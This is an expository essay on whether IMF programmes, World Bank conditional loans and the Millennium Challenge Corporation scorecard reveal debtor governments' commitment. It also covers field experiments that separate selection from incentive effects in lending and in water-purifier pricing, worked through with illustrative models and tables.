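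R = D − (m−1)V/(1−q) − a(Q+bS)

D is the debt, V is the cost of the investment and m−1 is its rate of return, so investing earns the country (m−1)V. If the country doesn't invest, it still has a chance q of a high income, and then it repays in full. If its income is low, it defaults, and creditors can seize only a fraction a of its low income, Q, and of bS, the later benefit of an IMF programme that costs S. If it invests, it repays in full even when it would otherwise have defaulted. It therefore invests if its earnings from the investment exceed this extra repayment, and rearranging that comparison gives the formula.

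Suppose the debt is 100, the investment earns 40 more than it costs, q is 0.2, creditors can seize 20 in a default, and there is no IMF programme. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Marchesi.) A country that does not invest expects to pay 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36. If it invests, it pays 100 and earns 40, a net cost of 60, so it passes up an investment worth 40. To get the country to invest, creditors must forgive at least 100 − 40/0.8 − 20 = 30.

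If the creditor forgives 40, a willing country invests, repays 60 and earns 40, so its net cost falls by 16, from 36 to 20. An unwilling country with the same luck still repays in full only one time in five, so forgiving 40 saves it only 8.

| Offer | Willing debtor's gain | Unwilling debtor's gain | Creditor receives from willing / unwilling debtor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relief | 0 | 0 | 36 / 36 |
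| Relief of 40, no condition | 16 | 8 | 60 / 28 |
| Relief of 40 for 12 in cash | 4 | −4, so it refuses | 72 / 36 |
| Relief of 40 for a programme that costs the country 12 | 4 | −4, so it refuses | 60 / 36 |

Unconditional relief benefits the creditor only if more than one debtor country in four is willing. If fewer are, the creditor does better by forgiving no debt, not even that of willing countries.

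A buyback solves this problem. The country pays the creditor 12 in cash, and the creditor cancels 40 of debt. Any price between 8 and 16 separates the types, because cancelling debt is worth more to a country that expects to repay it. But a country in a debt crisis may not have 12 to spend, and it will struggle to borrow the money because new lenders have the same doubts about it.

An IMF programme can replace the buyback because the country undergoes hardship instead of spending cash. Marchesi describes S as a loss of social welfare, for example from reduced social services. Both types lose 12 under the programme in the table, so they separate only because relief is worth more to one than to the other, as with the ordeals that Nichols and Zeckhauser described. A programme is a more wasteful test than a buyback because nobody receives the 12 that the country loses, whereas the 12 spent on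 a buyback goes to the creditor.

The reforms may make up some of that loss by raising later income, but the more they do so, the worse the programme works as a test, because an unwilling country finds it easier to accept. In the illustration, if the country recovered half the loss, an unwilling country would lose only about 7 by joining and would gain 8 from the relief, so the programme would have to be harsher to keep it out.

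### What keeps unwilling debtors out

The unwilling country in the table is only 4 better off refusing, and an IMF loan could easily make up the difference. Marchesi and Thomas allow for a loan alongside the debt reduction. An unwilling government in a crisis will sign if cheap foreign currency is worth more than 4 to it. As with poverty aid, accepting the condition then reflects both need and willingness.

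The country also has to go through the hardship after it signs. If it could keep the relief and abandon the programme after a third of the hardship, it would lose 4 and gain 8. The model therefore works only if the lender enforces its conditions, which development lenders have often failed to do. According to *IMF concern for reputation and conditional lending failure*, prolonged users of IMF money held about half of the Fund's programmes in 2001. A signature seems to be weak evidence of a fresh start when the country has signed many times before.

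If S is mainly a loss of services for the poor, a government that cares little about them may hardly notice it, and could accept a programme more easily than a government that cares about both its creditors and its citizens. Other conditions may have the opposite effect. Kern, Reinsberg and Shea (2023), in *Why cronies don't cry?*, argue that IMF involvement removes much of the political benefit that leaders get from Chinese loans. Leaders who rely on that benefit to stay in power have more to lose by signing, so a programme may deter them even if austerity does not.

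In the illustration, a programme separates the types if it costs between 8 and 16, but the IMF sets that cost, not the creditor, and has its own reasons for being strict or lenient. Dreher and Vaubel, in *The Causes and Consequences of IMF Conditionality*, model the Fund as a bureaucracy that values both lending and the power to impose conditions. They found that, from 1959 to 1999, the number of conditions per programme had a correlation of 0.71 with the previous year's use of Fund credit relative to members' quotas (the deposits that finance its loans). Boston University's *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, which makes recommendations for the Fund's 2026 review of its conditions, reports that countries aligned with Western shareholders are more likely to get loans with less stringent conditions. A private creditor should probably learn less when such a country signs up to a programme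 than when a country without powerful allies does.

All of this assumes that debt discourages investment. Diwan and Rodrik (1992) argue in *Debt Reduction, Adjustment Lending, and Burden Sharing* that this effect is generally small. If so, willing countries would mostly invest anyway, and creditors would have little reason to offer relief in exchange for a programme.

### Marchesi's test of the prediction

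If creditors treat a programme as evidence of willingness, countries that adopt one should be more likely to get debt relief afterwards. Marchesi tested this on 93 developing countries, using data from 1983 to 1996. She recorded whether each had adopted an IMF programme between 1985 and 1994, and whether creditors rescheduled some of its debt within two years of adoption. Rescheduling usually means postponing payments, but her measure also includes buybacks, bond exchanges and swaps of debt for equity.

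Simply comparing countries with and without IMF programmes could mislead, because whatever leads a country to the IMF may also affect whether its creditors agree to reschedule its debt. Marchesi used a bivariate probit, which jointly estimates two yes-or-no equations, one for adopting a programme and one for rescheduling. The model allows the unobserved influences on the two outcomes to be correlated. To tell the equations apart, she assumed that earlier IMF programmes and growth in government consumption affect rescheduling only through their effect on whether a country gets a programme.

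The coefficient on adopting a programme was 1.346, with a standard error of 0.487 and a p-value of 0.006. For a country that would otherwise have had a 20% chance of rescheduling, this implies a chance of about 69%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 33% to 93%, so the size of the link is much less certain than its existence. The only other significant influences on rescheduling were the country's total debt and whether it had joined the Baker or Brady plans, two international debt schemes of the period.

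The result fits the screening model, but it may partly reflect a rule of the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments. Marchesi notes that the Paris Club offered low-income countries easier terms only if they adopted an IMF programme. Her data include Paris Club reschedulings as well as commercial ones. The creditor governments may have made the rule to screen debtors or to change what debtors did.

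The mix of countries is another reason for doubt. Marchesi's list shows programmes in 75 of the 93 countries, and 11 of the 18 without one are small island states such as Vanuatu and St Lucia. If four in five countries pass a test, either few countries are unwilling or many unwilling ones pass too.

The unobserved influences on the two equations also had a correlation of −0.912, which means that countries more likely to adopt a programme for reasons missing from the data were much less likely, also for unmeasured reasons, to get a rescheduling. Sudden crises might explain this, if they drive governments to the Fund while making creditors more cautious. With so strong a correlation, the estimate depends heavily on Marchesi's two assumptions. The one about earlier programmes is questionable because a country's history with the IMF could also affect its reputation among other creditors.

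Marchesi also did not look at what countries did after adopting a programme. A more direct test of the screening model would be to check whether countries that accepted a programme in return for relief later invested and repaid more than similar countries that got relief without one.

### How lenders and rating agencies respond

Credit ratings also provide evidence of what creditors learn from IMF programmes. Countries in programmes tend to have poor ratings, but they often turn to the Fund because their credit is already getting worse. In *Stigma or Cushion?* (2020), Gehring and Lang studied credit ratings and investor assessments for 100 countries from 1987 to 2013. Because countries in trouble are more likely to sign, they used changes in the money the IMF has available to lend, which affect lending to some countries more than others. After this adjustment, programmes no longer appeared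 to harm creditworthiness and seemed to limit its decline. Comparisons within the same country over short periods also suggested that programmes send a favourable signal.

This is better evidence than Marchesi's that a programme itself improves how markets see a country, but it does not show that markets take the signature as proof of willingness. They may instead be responding to the IMF's money, which makes a default less likely in the short run, or to the required reforms, which may do the same later. But a large IMF loan also raises other creditors' losses if the country does default, because in practice the IMF gets its money back before they do, as *Doing More With Less* (2020) explains.

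Creditors might also be relying on the Fund's judgement rather than on the country's choice to accept a programme. The Bank of England paper *How can the IMF catalyse private capital flows* describes a signal that works when the IMF knows more than the market about the type of debtor. The Fund could then help creditors identify willing debtors even if its conditions placed no burden on them.

Gehring and Lang also analysed rating agencies' statements and found that agencies view programmes favourably if countries implement the reforms. This suggests that a signature alone does not convince them. Carrying out the reforms is harder for a government than signing, so it is probably better evidence of willingness, but it doesn't show what the government would do without the Fund's monitoring.

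### Domestic reasons to sign

In 2001, the IMF defined a country's "ownership" of a programme as its officials willingly accepting responsibility for policies they believe are in the country's interest. Konstantinidis and Reinsberg (2019), in *IMF Conditionality and Ownership*, describe the puzzle this raises about why a loan should be conditional on reforms the government already wants. In the screening model, the conditions keep out governments that don't want the reforms.

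Dhonte (1997) argues instead, in *Conditionality as an Instrument of Borrower Credibility*, that market-friendly policies will not attract private investment while investors fear that the government may reverse them. A government can make reversal less likely by accepting the Fund's conditions. This is commitment in the sense of binding oneself, and it could reassure investors even if they already knew exactly what the government wanted. Dhonte's argument and the screening model both predict that creditors will respond well to a programme, so Marchesi's test cannot distinguish between them.

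A third answer is that governments want someone to blame. Vreeland cites several scholars who make this argument, including Edwards and Santaella, who wrote that governments facing opposition to devaluation get the IMF to do their "dirty work". *Why do governments and the IMF enter into agreements?* (2003) uses records on 199 countries, from as early as 1952 up to 2000, to identify the two cases that least fit the idea that governments sign because they need a loan. Uruguay signed in 1990 with less need than any other country in a programme, and Tanzania stayed out in 1983 with more need than any other country without one. In *An Analytical Approach to the Politics of IMF Agreements* (2010), Vreeland adds that Tanzania wanted a loan with only weak conditions in 1976, but wanted both a loan and conditions in 1986.

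A government may sign an IMF programme so that it can blame the Fund for unpopular reforms, and what its signature shows depends on whether it wants those reforms. A government that wants them but faces opposition at home signs because the conditions help it. Its signature is good evidence that it wants the reforms, though not because the conditions were hard to accept. A government that only wants the money may also sign, hoping that voters will blame the Fund for the hardship. In the illustration, an unwilling government would sign if shifting blame let it escape more than a third of the programme's burden. A creditor that sees only the signature can't tell these two governments apart.

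Political security can have the same effect as a scapegoat. Williams finds that authoritarian leaders are more likely to take part in IMF agreements and stay in power longer after reform, while democratic leaders are more willing to face a crisis on their own. If so, a democratic government may refuse a programme because it fears losing the next election, and a creditor would be wrong to interpret the refusal as unwillingness to repay.

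### Evidence that could tell the explanations apart

Survey experiments have tested whether blaming the Fund works. For *Is the IMF a Scapegoat?* (2024), Abouharb, Brown and colleagues recruited 1,946 Kenyans through Facebook while the country was in an IMF programme that required tax rises and spending cuts. They randomly assigned each person one of three fictional newspaper articles. One described a need for reforms, another presented the reforms as an IMF demand that the government could hardly refuse, and a third added that the opposition blamed the government.

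Blaming the IMF raised support for President William Ruto by 7% of a standard deviation, or 10% when the researchers adjusted for whether people had taken in the article. The effect fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant when the opposition responded. People blamed the IMF more after reading that it had demanded the reforms, but on a separate scale they blamed Ruto just as much as before. When they had to choose between the two, the share blaming Ruto fell by about 12 percentage points, so how successful scapegoating appears can depend on how people are asked about blame.

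*The Scapegoating Hypothesis Revisited* (Abouharb, Reinsberg and Heinkelmann-Wild 2026) reports an even smaller effect from an experiment in Pakistan in June 2023. Neither active blame-shifting nor keeping quiet in the hope that others would blame the Fund moved responsibility to the IMF.

These results make the scapegoat explanation less convincing, at least where an opposition can reply. They also support the screening model, because a government that cannot shift the blame suffers more political damage from a programme. But one article is a much weaker treatment than months of speeches, and governments may sign because they believe blaming the Fund will work, even if it doesn't. Dreher and Vaubel cite evidence that IMF lending is larger after elections, when voters have the most time to forget. They also report that net lending tends to be larger before elections, which fits better with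 a government that wants money to spend.

There is some evidence of a selection effect in growth data. In Vreeland's sample of 79 countries from 1970 to 1990, annual growth was 2.35 percentage points lower in country-years under an IMF programme. Earlier studies that compared countries in similar observed conditions had generally found no harm from programmes. Vreeland also corrected for unobserved differences and found that programmes reduced growth. This suggests that the countries that signed had some unobserved advantage that masked the harm in the earlier studies.

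That advantage could be the "political will" that IMF officials often talk about, which is roughly what a creditor hopes to detect. But Vreeland notes that it could equally be public trust. A trusted government may find it easier to stick with a programme, and voters are more likely to believe it when it blames the Fund. So even clear evidence of selection would not show that willingness to repay was the basis for it.

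Dreher and Vaubel studied 206 letters of intent, the documents in which governments set out their promises to the Fund, from 1997 to 2003. The number of conditions had no significant effect on any of the five policy and economic measures they examined. Perhaps governments ignored the extra conditions or would have made the same changes without them. In either case, adding conditions may not have made a programme much harder to accept, which is another reason for caution. The number of conditions is a crude measure of their severity, though, since one large devaluation can hurt more than a dozen reporting requirements.

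The IMF's own reviews are unlikely to show whether its programmes screen out unwilling governments if they cover only countries that signed. The staff presentation for the IMF's *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025) describes a study of whether 132 programmes approved between 2018 and 2024 improved countries' prospects. High completion rates among these countries would be encouraging, but only a comparison with countries that stayed out could show whether unwilling governments had refused.

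Programmes without loans come closer to such a test. Under its Policy Support Instrument, the Fund held low-income countries to the standards of an ordinary programme but lent them nothing, so a need for IMF money could not explain why a government accepted. The government might still have wanted a scapegoat, or hoped that the Fund's approval would bring in money from other donors.

Creditors can also look for reforms that a programme does not require. Vreeland mentions Susan Stokes's examples of countries whose reforms went well beyond what international economists had advised. A government that only wanted the loan would have little reason to go so far. But a very demanding programme leaves little room for voluntary reform, a problem that *IMF Conditionality and the Local Ownership of Reforms* (2020) raises about the Greek bailout. When a programme prescribes almost every major policy,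 creditors will struggle to distinguish a reforming government from a reluctant one that complies.

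## World Bank loans and the Millennium Challenge Corporation

A government that promises reforms it does not want takes a risk only if the lender will stop paying when the reforms do not happen. Until the 1980s, development aid mostly financed investments such as roads and dams. Donors then came to believe that bad policies held poor countries back more than a shortage of money did, and the World Bank began to make structural adjustment loans, which supported reforms such as freer trade and privatisation. The Bank paid these loans in instalments, so it could stop if a government broke its word, but in the 1980s and 1990s it usually kept paying.

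Zambia received four of these loans in the 1980s, worth $212 million in total. Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, report that the Bank's evaluators judged three of them failures because the government had not carried out the reforms satisfactorily. The Bank still paid out more than 98% of the money.

### What a signature is worth if the money comes anyway

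Suppose a grant is worth 12 to a government and requires a reform that costs a committed government 5 and an uncommitted one 15. If the donor pays only after the reform is done, the committed government gains 7 by accepting, and the uncommitted one refuses because it would lose 3. But a government can also sign and then do nothing. If the donor pays anyway with probability p, this is worth 12p, however demanding the condition is.

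| Chance of payment without reform (p) | Gain from signing and doing nothing | Committed government | Uncommitted government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Signs and reforms | Has no reason to sign |
| 0.25 | 3 | Signs and reforms | Signs, does not reform |
| 0.75 | 9 | Signs, does not reform | Signs, does not reform |
| 1 | 12 | Signs, does not reform | Signs, does not reform |

Unless signing is itself costly, the uncommitted government will accept any offer with a chance of payment above zero, so both types of government sign (a pooling outcome). Once p exceeds 7/12, even the committed government does better by taking the money without carrying out the reform.

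A donor that responds to broken promises by asking for more makes things worse. If the donor doubles the required reform, the uncommitted government still signs, because it was never going to carry the reform out. The committed government now gains only 2 by reforming, so it gives up once p exceeds 1/6.

When p is low, the donor can still learn something from what governments do after signing, since only committed governments reform. The information comes too late for the current loan but could guide the next one.

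### Which programmes succeeded

Dollar and Svensson started with 272 adjustment loans completed between 1980 and 1995, and had the political data they needed for 220 of them, in 67 countries. They used ratings from the Bank's Operations Evaluation Department, which reports to the Bank's board rather than its management. The department judged whether a programme had achieved its broader aim, such as more open trade, not just whether the government had met each condition. These judgements are subjective, but they match other evidence. Successful programmes were associated with a fall in inflation of almost 33 percentage points by three years after they ended.

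More than a third of the programmes failed. The table compares the 182 loans with the fullest data.

| Average or share | 117 successful loans | 65 failed loans |
|---|---|---|
| Democratically elected government | 50% | 32% |
| Government crises during the programme | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Size of loan | $160 million | $153 million |
| Staff weeks spent preparing the loan | 141 | 128 |
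| Staff weeks spent supervising it | 69 | 101 |

Dollar and Svensson used a probit model to estimate each programme's chance of success. With other characteristics at their average, a recently elected government had a 95% chance, compared with about 65% for an unelected leader in power for 13 years. Political instability and high ethnic division reduced the chance. Predictions based on these political facts alone were correct 75% of the time, a useful but modest improvement on the roughly 64% achieved by predicting success every time.

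Failed loans received about 50% more supervision than successful ones, probably because the Bank sent staff to rescue programmes that were already in trouble. To correct for this, Dollar and Svensson used variables such as a country's region and population, which affected how much staff time the Bank provided but, they argue, did not otherwise affect success. After this correction, neither preparation nor supervision had a detectable effect. But it roughly tripled the margins of error, so a moderate effect could easily have been missed.

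The similar number of conditions in the two groups suggests that longer lists neither kept out governments that would fail nor made them reform. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the Bank may have imposed more conditions on governments it distrusted, in which case the conditions could have helped even though the averages were close. The study also covers only countries that received loans, so it cannot show how many governments the conditions deterred or whether the offer of a loan led any government to reform.

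Dollar and Svensson conclude that donors should identify reformers rather than try to create them. But using the study's predictors to select governments would be harsh. A government cannot make its country less ethnically divided, and a donor that selected on that basis would exclude committed governments along with uncommitted ones.

### Why donors pay for failed reforms

A donor's concern for the poor can undermine its threat to withhold aid. In *When Is Foreign Aid Policy Credible?* (2000), Svensson argues that donors give partly according to need, and that governments that expect this have little reason to improve the lives of their poor. Economists call this the Samaritan's dilemma.

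Suppose a grant costs the donor 10. The donor values its effect on poor people at 12 if the government has reformed and at 16 if it has not, because they then need it more. The reform itself is worth another 20 to the donor. If the donor could commit to paying only for reform, and the government reformed in response, the donor would gain 22. But once the government has failed to reform, the donor gains 6 by paying and nothing by refusing, so it pays. The government expects this and does not reform.

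Aid can be wasted, and it can also discourage governments from helping the poor. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, points out that if helping the poor reduces a government's future aid, the donor is in effect taxing governments that do so.

One remedy is to delegate the decision to an agency that cares less about poverty than the donor does. In the example, an agency that valued the grant at only 8 after a failed reform would refuse to pay, and the government would then have a reason to reform. In *Samaritan Agents*, a preliminary paper, Hagen (2003) disputes this as a general rule and finds cases in which the donor does better with an agent that cares more about poverty.

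The dilemma arises only if aid still does a lot of good after reform has failed. Dollar and Svensson cite research finding that aid promotes growth only where policies are good. If so, the 16 in the example might really be 9, and even a donor who cared deeply about the poor would refuse to pay. Svensson also cites studies finding that almost half of the aid from rich countries was not guided by concern for poverty. Altruism therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the payments.

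A more mundane explanation is that officials have budgets to spend. Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, observes that most donors first allocate money to a country and decide later whether to pay it out. By then the money usually has no other use, so an official who withholds it gives up a programme and gets nothing in return. If so, payment should not depend on what the recipient does. In data on about 200 adjustment programmes, Svensson found that the share of money paid out was uncorrelated with whether governments reformed.

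Evidence from Sida, the Swedish aid agency, supports the same conclusion. Svensson cites a study in which only 2% of the staff interviewed said that promotion depended on how well their past projects had performed. In many country departments, as much as 40% of the year's spending occurred in the last two months of the budget cycle. A former chief economist of the agency noted that unspent money could lead to a smaller budget the next year, and that by the time anyone evaluated a project, most of those responsible had moved to other jobs.

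Officials who gain nothing from good results also have little reason to look for failures. In the early 1990s, Uganda's government paid grants to primary schools, largely with donors' money, and the World Bank helped monitor the grants. The central accounts showed regular payments, so the government would have appeared to comply fully with a condition on the education budget. But a survey of 250 schools found that only 13% of the money had reached the schools between 1991 and 1995, and that most schools had received nothing. After the government began publishing the payments in newspapers so that parents and head teachers could check them, the share reaching schools rose to 80% by 2001. Svensson attributes a significant part of the improvement to this publicity.

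### When stopping a loan embarrasses the lender

The IMF has a further reason to keep lending, because it also advises governments on reform and monitors their progress. In Marchesi and Sabani's model (*IMF concern for reputation and conditional lending failure*, 2004), a good monitor notices early when a government departs from its programme and can force it to comply. Outsiders cannot see the reforms at first, but they can see whether the IMF continues to lend. If it stops, they infer that the reforms have failed and that the IMF probably monitored them badly.

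Suppose outsiders think the IMF is equally likely to be a good monitor, which secures reform 80% of the time, or a bad one, which does so 40% of the time. Suppose also that half of all failed programmes deserve a second loan, for example because the country's finances are still sound. If the IMF stopped lending in exactly the other half, Bayes' rule gives the following chances that it is a good monitor:

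- after it stops lending: (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 25%
- after it continues lending: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 56%

An IMF that cares about its reputation will therefore make some loans it should refuse. Governments anticipate this and reform less than they otherwise would.

The embarrassment should be greater the longer the IMF has worked with a country, since it has had more chances to notice problems. Marchesi and Sabani tested this on 53 middle-income countries from 1982 to 2001, using each country's debt to the IMF as a measure of the relationship's length. After allowing for economic conditions, they found that the IMF lent more to countries that already owed it more. Debts to other official lenders had no clear effect.

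Marchesi and Sabani acknowledge that the result also fits a simpler explanation. A lender may make new loans so that a country can repay old ones, which postpones a default. Under either explanation, a threat to stop lending is least believable for long-standing borrowers. *Prolonged Use and Conditionality Failure* (Marchesi and Sabani 2006) reports the IMF evaluation office's finding that these borrowers had fewer and softer conditions than others and were not monitored more closely.

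Marchesi and Sabani propose that the IMF design and monitor programmes while a separate body decides whether to lend. The IMF could then report a failure without having to end its own loan, although it might still be reluctant to admit noticing the problem too late.

### Making governments compete for a fixed sum

Svensson's 2003 paper proposes a different remedy, in which a donor commits money to a group of countries and divides it according to how well each performs. An official who gives less to one country can then give more to another and still spend the whole budget.

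Suppose a donor has 24 for two governments. Normally it would set aside 12 for each. In a competition, it gives 18 to the government that reforms more and 6 to the other, or 12 to each if they tie. Reforming moves a government from second place to a tie or from a tie to first place, and either move is worth 6. If the reform again costs a committed government 5 and an uncommitted one 15, only the committed government will carry it out.

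Competition also helps when the donor can see results but not effort. If a fall in commodity prices hurts both economies equally, both governments might miss a fixed growth target, but the donor can still compare them to see which did better.

But a comparison shows only how governments rank. Two uncommitted governments would tie without reforming and receive 12 each, the same as two committed governments that reformed. The donor cannot tell these cases apart if it cannot distinguish the effect of reform from that of a shock that hits both countries. This problem is less likely in a larger group, which will more often contain governments of both types.

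Governments might also collude. Two committed governments end up with 7 each after paying for the reform, but would keep 12 each if neither reformed. The deal would be fragile, because either government could break it and end up with 18 − 5 = 13. Svensson assumes that governments do not collude, and recommends further research on the question.

Competition solves the problem of unspent budgets better than it solves the Samaritan's dilemma. A donor who cares about the poor may still want to give the larger share to the losing country, where need may be greater. The threat to give the loser less is believable only if money does more good in the country that reformed. Governments may also find it hard to plan around uncertain payments, although a donor can reduce this uncertainty by awarding only part of its aid through the competition.

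### The Millennium Challenge Corporation

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US agency that Congress created in 2004, judges countries on their existing policies before it offers them a large grant, called a compact. A government gains nothing by promising reforms it will not carry out, because it must show results before it becomes eligible.

A former US ambassador to Côte d'Ivoire describes how the Millennium Challenge Corporation selects countries in the Atlantic Council's *The ‘MCC Effect’ is real. The Trump administration must not overlook it*. Each year the agency publishes a scorecard for each country, with indicators based on third-party data. To pass an indicator, a country must reach a set score and do better than half of the countries in its income group. As in Svensson's competition, a country can improve and still fail because others improved more. A country that passes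 the scorecard must then develop a convincing proposal with the agency before it can receive a grant.

The scorecard now has 22 indicators, covering economic freedom, investment in people and just government. According to allAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026), a country must pass at least 11 and also meet standards for personal freedom and for either control of corruption or government accountability. Liberia passed 12, including personal freedom and control of corruption, but scored only 9% on employment opportunities and 25% on girls' completion of primary school. If Liberia had passed two fewer indicators, it would have failed the scorecard, so a small change in the data or in other countries' results can decide whether a government appears to qualify.

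The ambassador's main evidence that countries reform in order to qualify is Côte d'Ivoire. When President Alassane Ouattara took office in 2011, the country was far from passing. He made passing a priority, and the country passed within a few years. It then secured a compact that eventually exceeded $536 million.

This shows that a government can take the scorecard seriously, but not how much the scorecard changed policy. Ouattara was a former deputy head of the IMF who believed that good government would attract investors, so he might have made many of the same reforms without the MCC. The country was also recovering from an armed conflict, which probably raised its scores anyway. The ambassador was writing to persuade the Trump administration to keep the agency. A stronger test would compare candidate countries with those slightly too rich to be candidates, before and after the agency was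 created.

### Commitment, capacity and wealth

A good record can reflect a government's priorities, its administrative skill or its country's wealth. Suppose a country needs a score of 20 to become eligible, and eligibility is worth 12. Each extra point reduces a committed government's payoff by 1 and an uncommitted government's by 3.

| Government | Starting score | Cost of reaching 20 | Result |
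|---|---|---|---|
| Committed, weak administration | 14 | 6 | Qualifies |
| Uncommitted, weak administration | 14 | 18 | Does not try |
| Uncommitted, strong administration | 19 | 3 | Qualifies |
| Committed, very weak administration | 6 | 14 | Does not try |

The standard separates committed from uncommitted governments that start from the same score, but it also admits an uncommitted government that is already close to meeting it and excludes a committed one that has too far to go. Svensson makes the related criticism that few poor countries meet the criteria when countries are selected on their institutions.

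Comparing countries within income groups corrects for some of this, but a country's result can depend heavily on which group it is in. Côte d'Ivoire failed the scorecard in its first year after moving from the lower-income group to the lower-middle-income group, although nothing in the ambassador's account suggests that its government had become less committed. It soon passed again at the higher standard.

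The agency could also reward improvement instead of the level a country has reached. In the table, the committed government that qualifies has to gain 6 points and the uncommitted one only 1, so improvement would distinguish them better. But this would give nothing to governments that had reformed earlier, and might encourage others to delay reforms until the reward was available.

Some indicators are probably better evidence of commitment than others. A poor government may be unable to afford enough schools or clinics, but it can stop jailing journalists at little financial cost, since it mainly gives up power. This is a reason to make personal freedom a compulsory criterion, as the MCC does, though a government may respect the press and still care little about the poor.

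Liberia's record is hard to interpret for another reason. allAfrica's *Liberia On Cusp of Securing Second Compact* reports that the country failed for nearly a decade to secure a second compact, and attributes this to corruption and weak financial management but also to Ebola, Covid-19 and poor infrastructure. In December 2025, the MCC's board reaffirmed Liberia's eligibility, and the agency's managing director for Africa said the success of the first compact had counted in the country's favour. But Liberia signed that compact in 2015 under Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and completed it in 2021 under George Weah, and Joseph Boakai's government is now seeking the second. A good record under two earlier presidents may show that the civil service can manage a large grant, but it is weak evidence of what Boakai wants.

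The later stages of the process also test capacity. allAfrica's *Liberia Confident of a Second MCC Compact* lists limited statistics and poor coordination between ministries among the obstacles.

### Reforming for a donor that may not pay

The Atlantic Council article describes how the Trump administration reviewed US foreign aid in 2025 and left the MCC's future in doubt. The agency survived and is still preparing new grants. In September 2026, allAfrica's *MCC Eyes September 2027 Approval* reported that the board might approve Liberia's compact in September 2027, with a signing ceremony that December.

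A country's terms could still change after it had qualified. The San Pedro Sun's *Government of Belize Signs Modified MCC Compact* (2026) reports that after the review, Belize agreed to modify its $125 million compact, moving $20 million of US money from education to energy and contributing more of its own to both projects. Belize kept the full grant, and its government may have welcomed the energy investment, but another government deciding whether to reform would have reason to expect that the US might later change what it had offered.

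Suppose again that a grant is worth 12 and that qualifying costs a committed government 5 and an uncommitted one 15. If q is the chance that the US eventually pays, the committed government will reform for the sake of the grant only if 12q is more than 5, so when q is below about 0.42, the offer changes neither government's policy.

Other sources of finance raise this threshold. If money from other donors reduced the value of a US grant to 6, q would have to exceed 0.83. The Expert Group for Aid Studies (2023), which reviews research for the Swedish government, finds that competition from new donors has already made policy conditions less effective.

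An unreliable donor therefore has the opposite effect on selection from one that always pays. The World Bank's willingness to pay for failed reforms gave uncommitted governments a reason to sign, whereas doubt about whether the MCC will pay for successful reforms discourages governments that would have reformed only for the money. Those that still qualify will mostly have wanted the reforms anyway, though some will be able to pass with little effort. The scorecard might then become a slightly better guide to what weak but reforming governments want, even though fewer governments would reform because of it.

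Delay adds to the doubt, because Liberia's government would sign the compact two years after the board's decision to reaffirm its eligibility and less than a year before the next US presidential election.

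## Field experiments that separate selection from incentives

Nobody can tell from Côte d'Ivoire's record whether the scorecard changed the government's plans or rewarded plans it already had. Most evidence about countries has this weakness, because a government that signs an agreement chooses the terms and is then bound by them. Researchers can separate selection from incentives more easily among households and individual borrowers, whose terms they can assign at random.

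### Changing the terms after people accept

Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated selection from incentives in lending. When a lender raises its interest rate, defaults may rise because safer borrowers stay away (selection) or because those who do borrow have less reason to repay (incentives). Karlan and Zinman offered loans at one rate, then lowered it for some of the people who accepted. The table uses invented default rates to show how this separates the two effects.

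| Rate people agreed to | Rate they were charged | Share who default |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 14% |
| High | Low | 11% |
| Low | Low | 9% |

Among people charged the low rate, those who had agreed to the high rate default 2 percentage points more often than those who had agreed to the low one. Both groups face the same terms, so this gap is a selection effect. Among people who had agreed to the high rate, charging the low rate instead reduces defaults by 3 percentage points. This is an incentive effect, because the same kind of people accepted the offer. A lender that charged each borrower the rate it had offered them would see only the combined gap of 5 points and could not separate the two effects.

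Karlan and Zinman ran an experiment in 2003 with a South African company that made small loans to poor workers, typically at about 200% a year. The company mailed offers at random interest rates to 57,533 former customers, and 5,028 applied. Loan officers approved 4,348 of them before anyone knew what rate they would pay. A computer then revealed the actual rate, which was lower than the rate in the mailed offer in 41% of cases. The company also promised 47% of borrowers, chosen at random, that they would keep their rate on new loans for a year if they repaid on time.

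This promise reduced defaults by 13% to 21%, depending on the measure. The reduction must be an incentive effect, because borrowers heard about the promise only after completing the paperwork. Borrowers who had accepted higher offers also defaulted more, but this difference was never statistically significant.

Selection may still have mattered. Karlan and Zinman estimate that cutting the monthly offer rate by 3.5 percentage points, the average discount in the experiment, would have lowered the share of debt past due by about 1.75 points. The promise of cheaper future loans lowered it by 1.9 points. The two effects may have been similar in size, but the experiment measured selection less precisely. Everyone in the experiment had also borrowed from the company before and repaid well, so many of the riskiest borrowers were already excluded. The company also wrote to 8,000 people who had never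 borrowed from it, but only three responded.

A condition can also attract the wrong people. Raising a loan's interest rate, for example, may drive away the better borrowers, because someone who expects to default cares less about the rate than someone who expects to repay. The World Bank's adjustment loans had the same flaw, since demanding reforms did not deter governments that never meant to carry them out. A test of commitment works better if it requires a sacrifice even from people who later break their promises.

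### Charging for clean water in Zambia

Some charities argue that people who get health products free often fail to use them. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2007), in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, give two reasons this could be true. Charging for a water purifier, for example, may keep out people who would not use it, or having paid may make buyers feel that they ought to use it.

In 2006, researchers sold Clorin, a chlorine solution for drinking water, to households in poor districts of Lusaka. A bottle treats about a month's water for a family of six. Sellers reached 1,004 households and offered each a bottle at a random price between 300 and 800 kwacha. The shop price was roughly 800 kwacha, or about 25 US cents. Households that agreed to buy then opened a sealed envelope containing a random discount, and about 40% of them got the bottle free. About two weeks later, surveyors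 returned to 890 of the households, asked whether they had treated their water and tested it for chlorine.

Each extra 100 kwacha on the offer price reduced the share of households that bought Clorin by 7 percentage points and raised the share of buyers who used it in their drinking water by 3 to 4 points. The amount buyers paid after the discount made no consistent difference to use. Higher offer prices selected buyers who were more likely to use Clorin, but paying more did not make them use it more.

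The sellers also learned something from willingness to pay that they would not have learned from a survey. When Ashraf and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as wealth and education, the selection effect shrank by only about a tenth.

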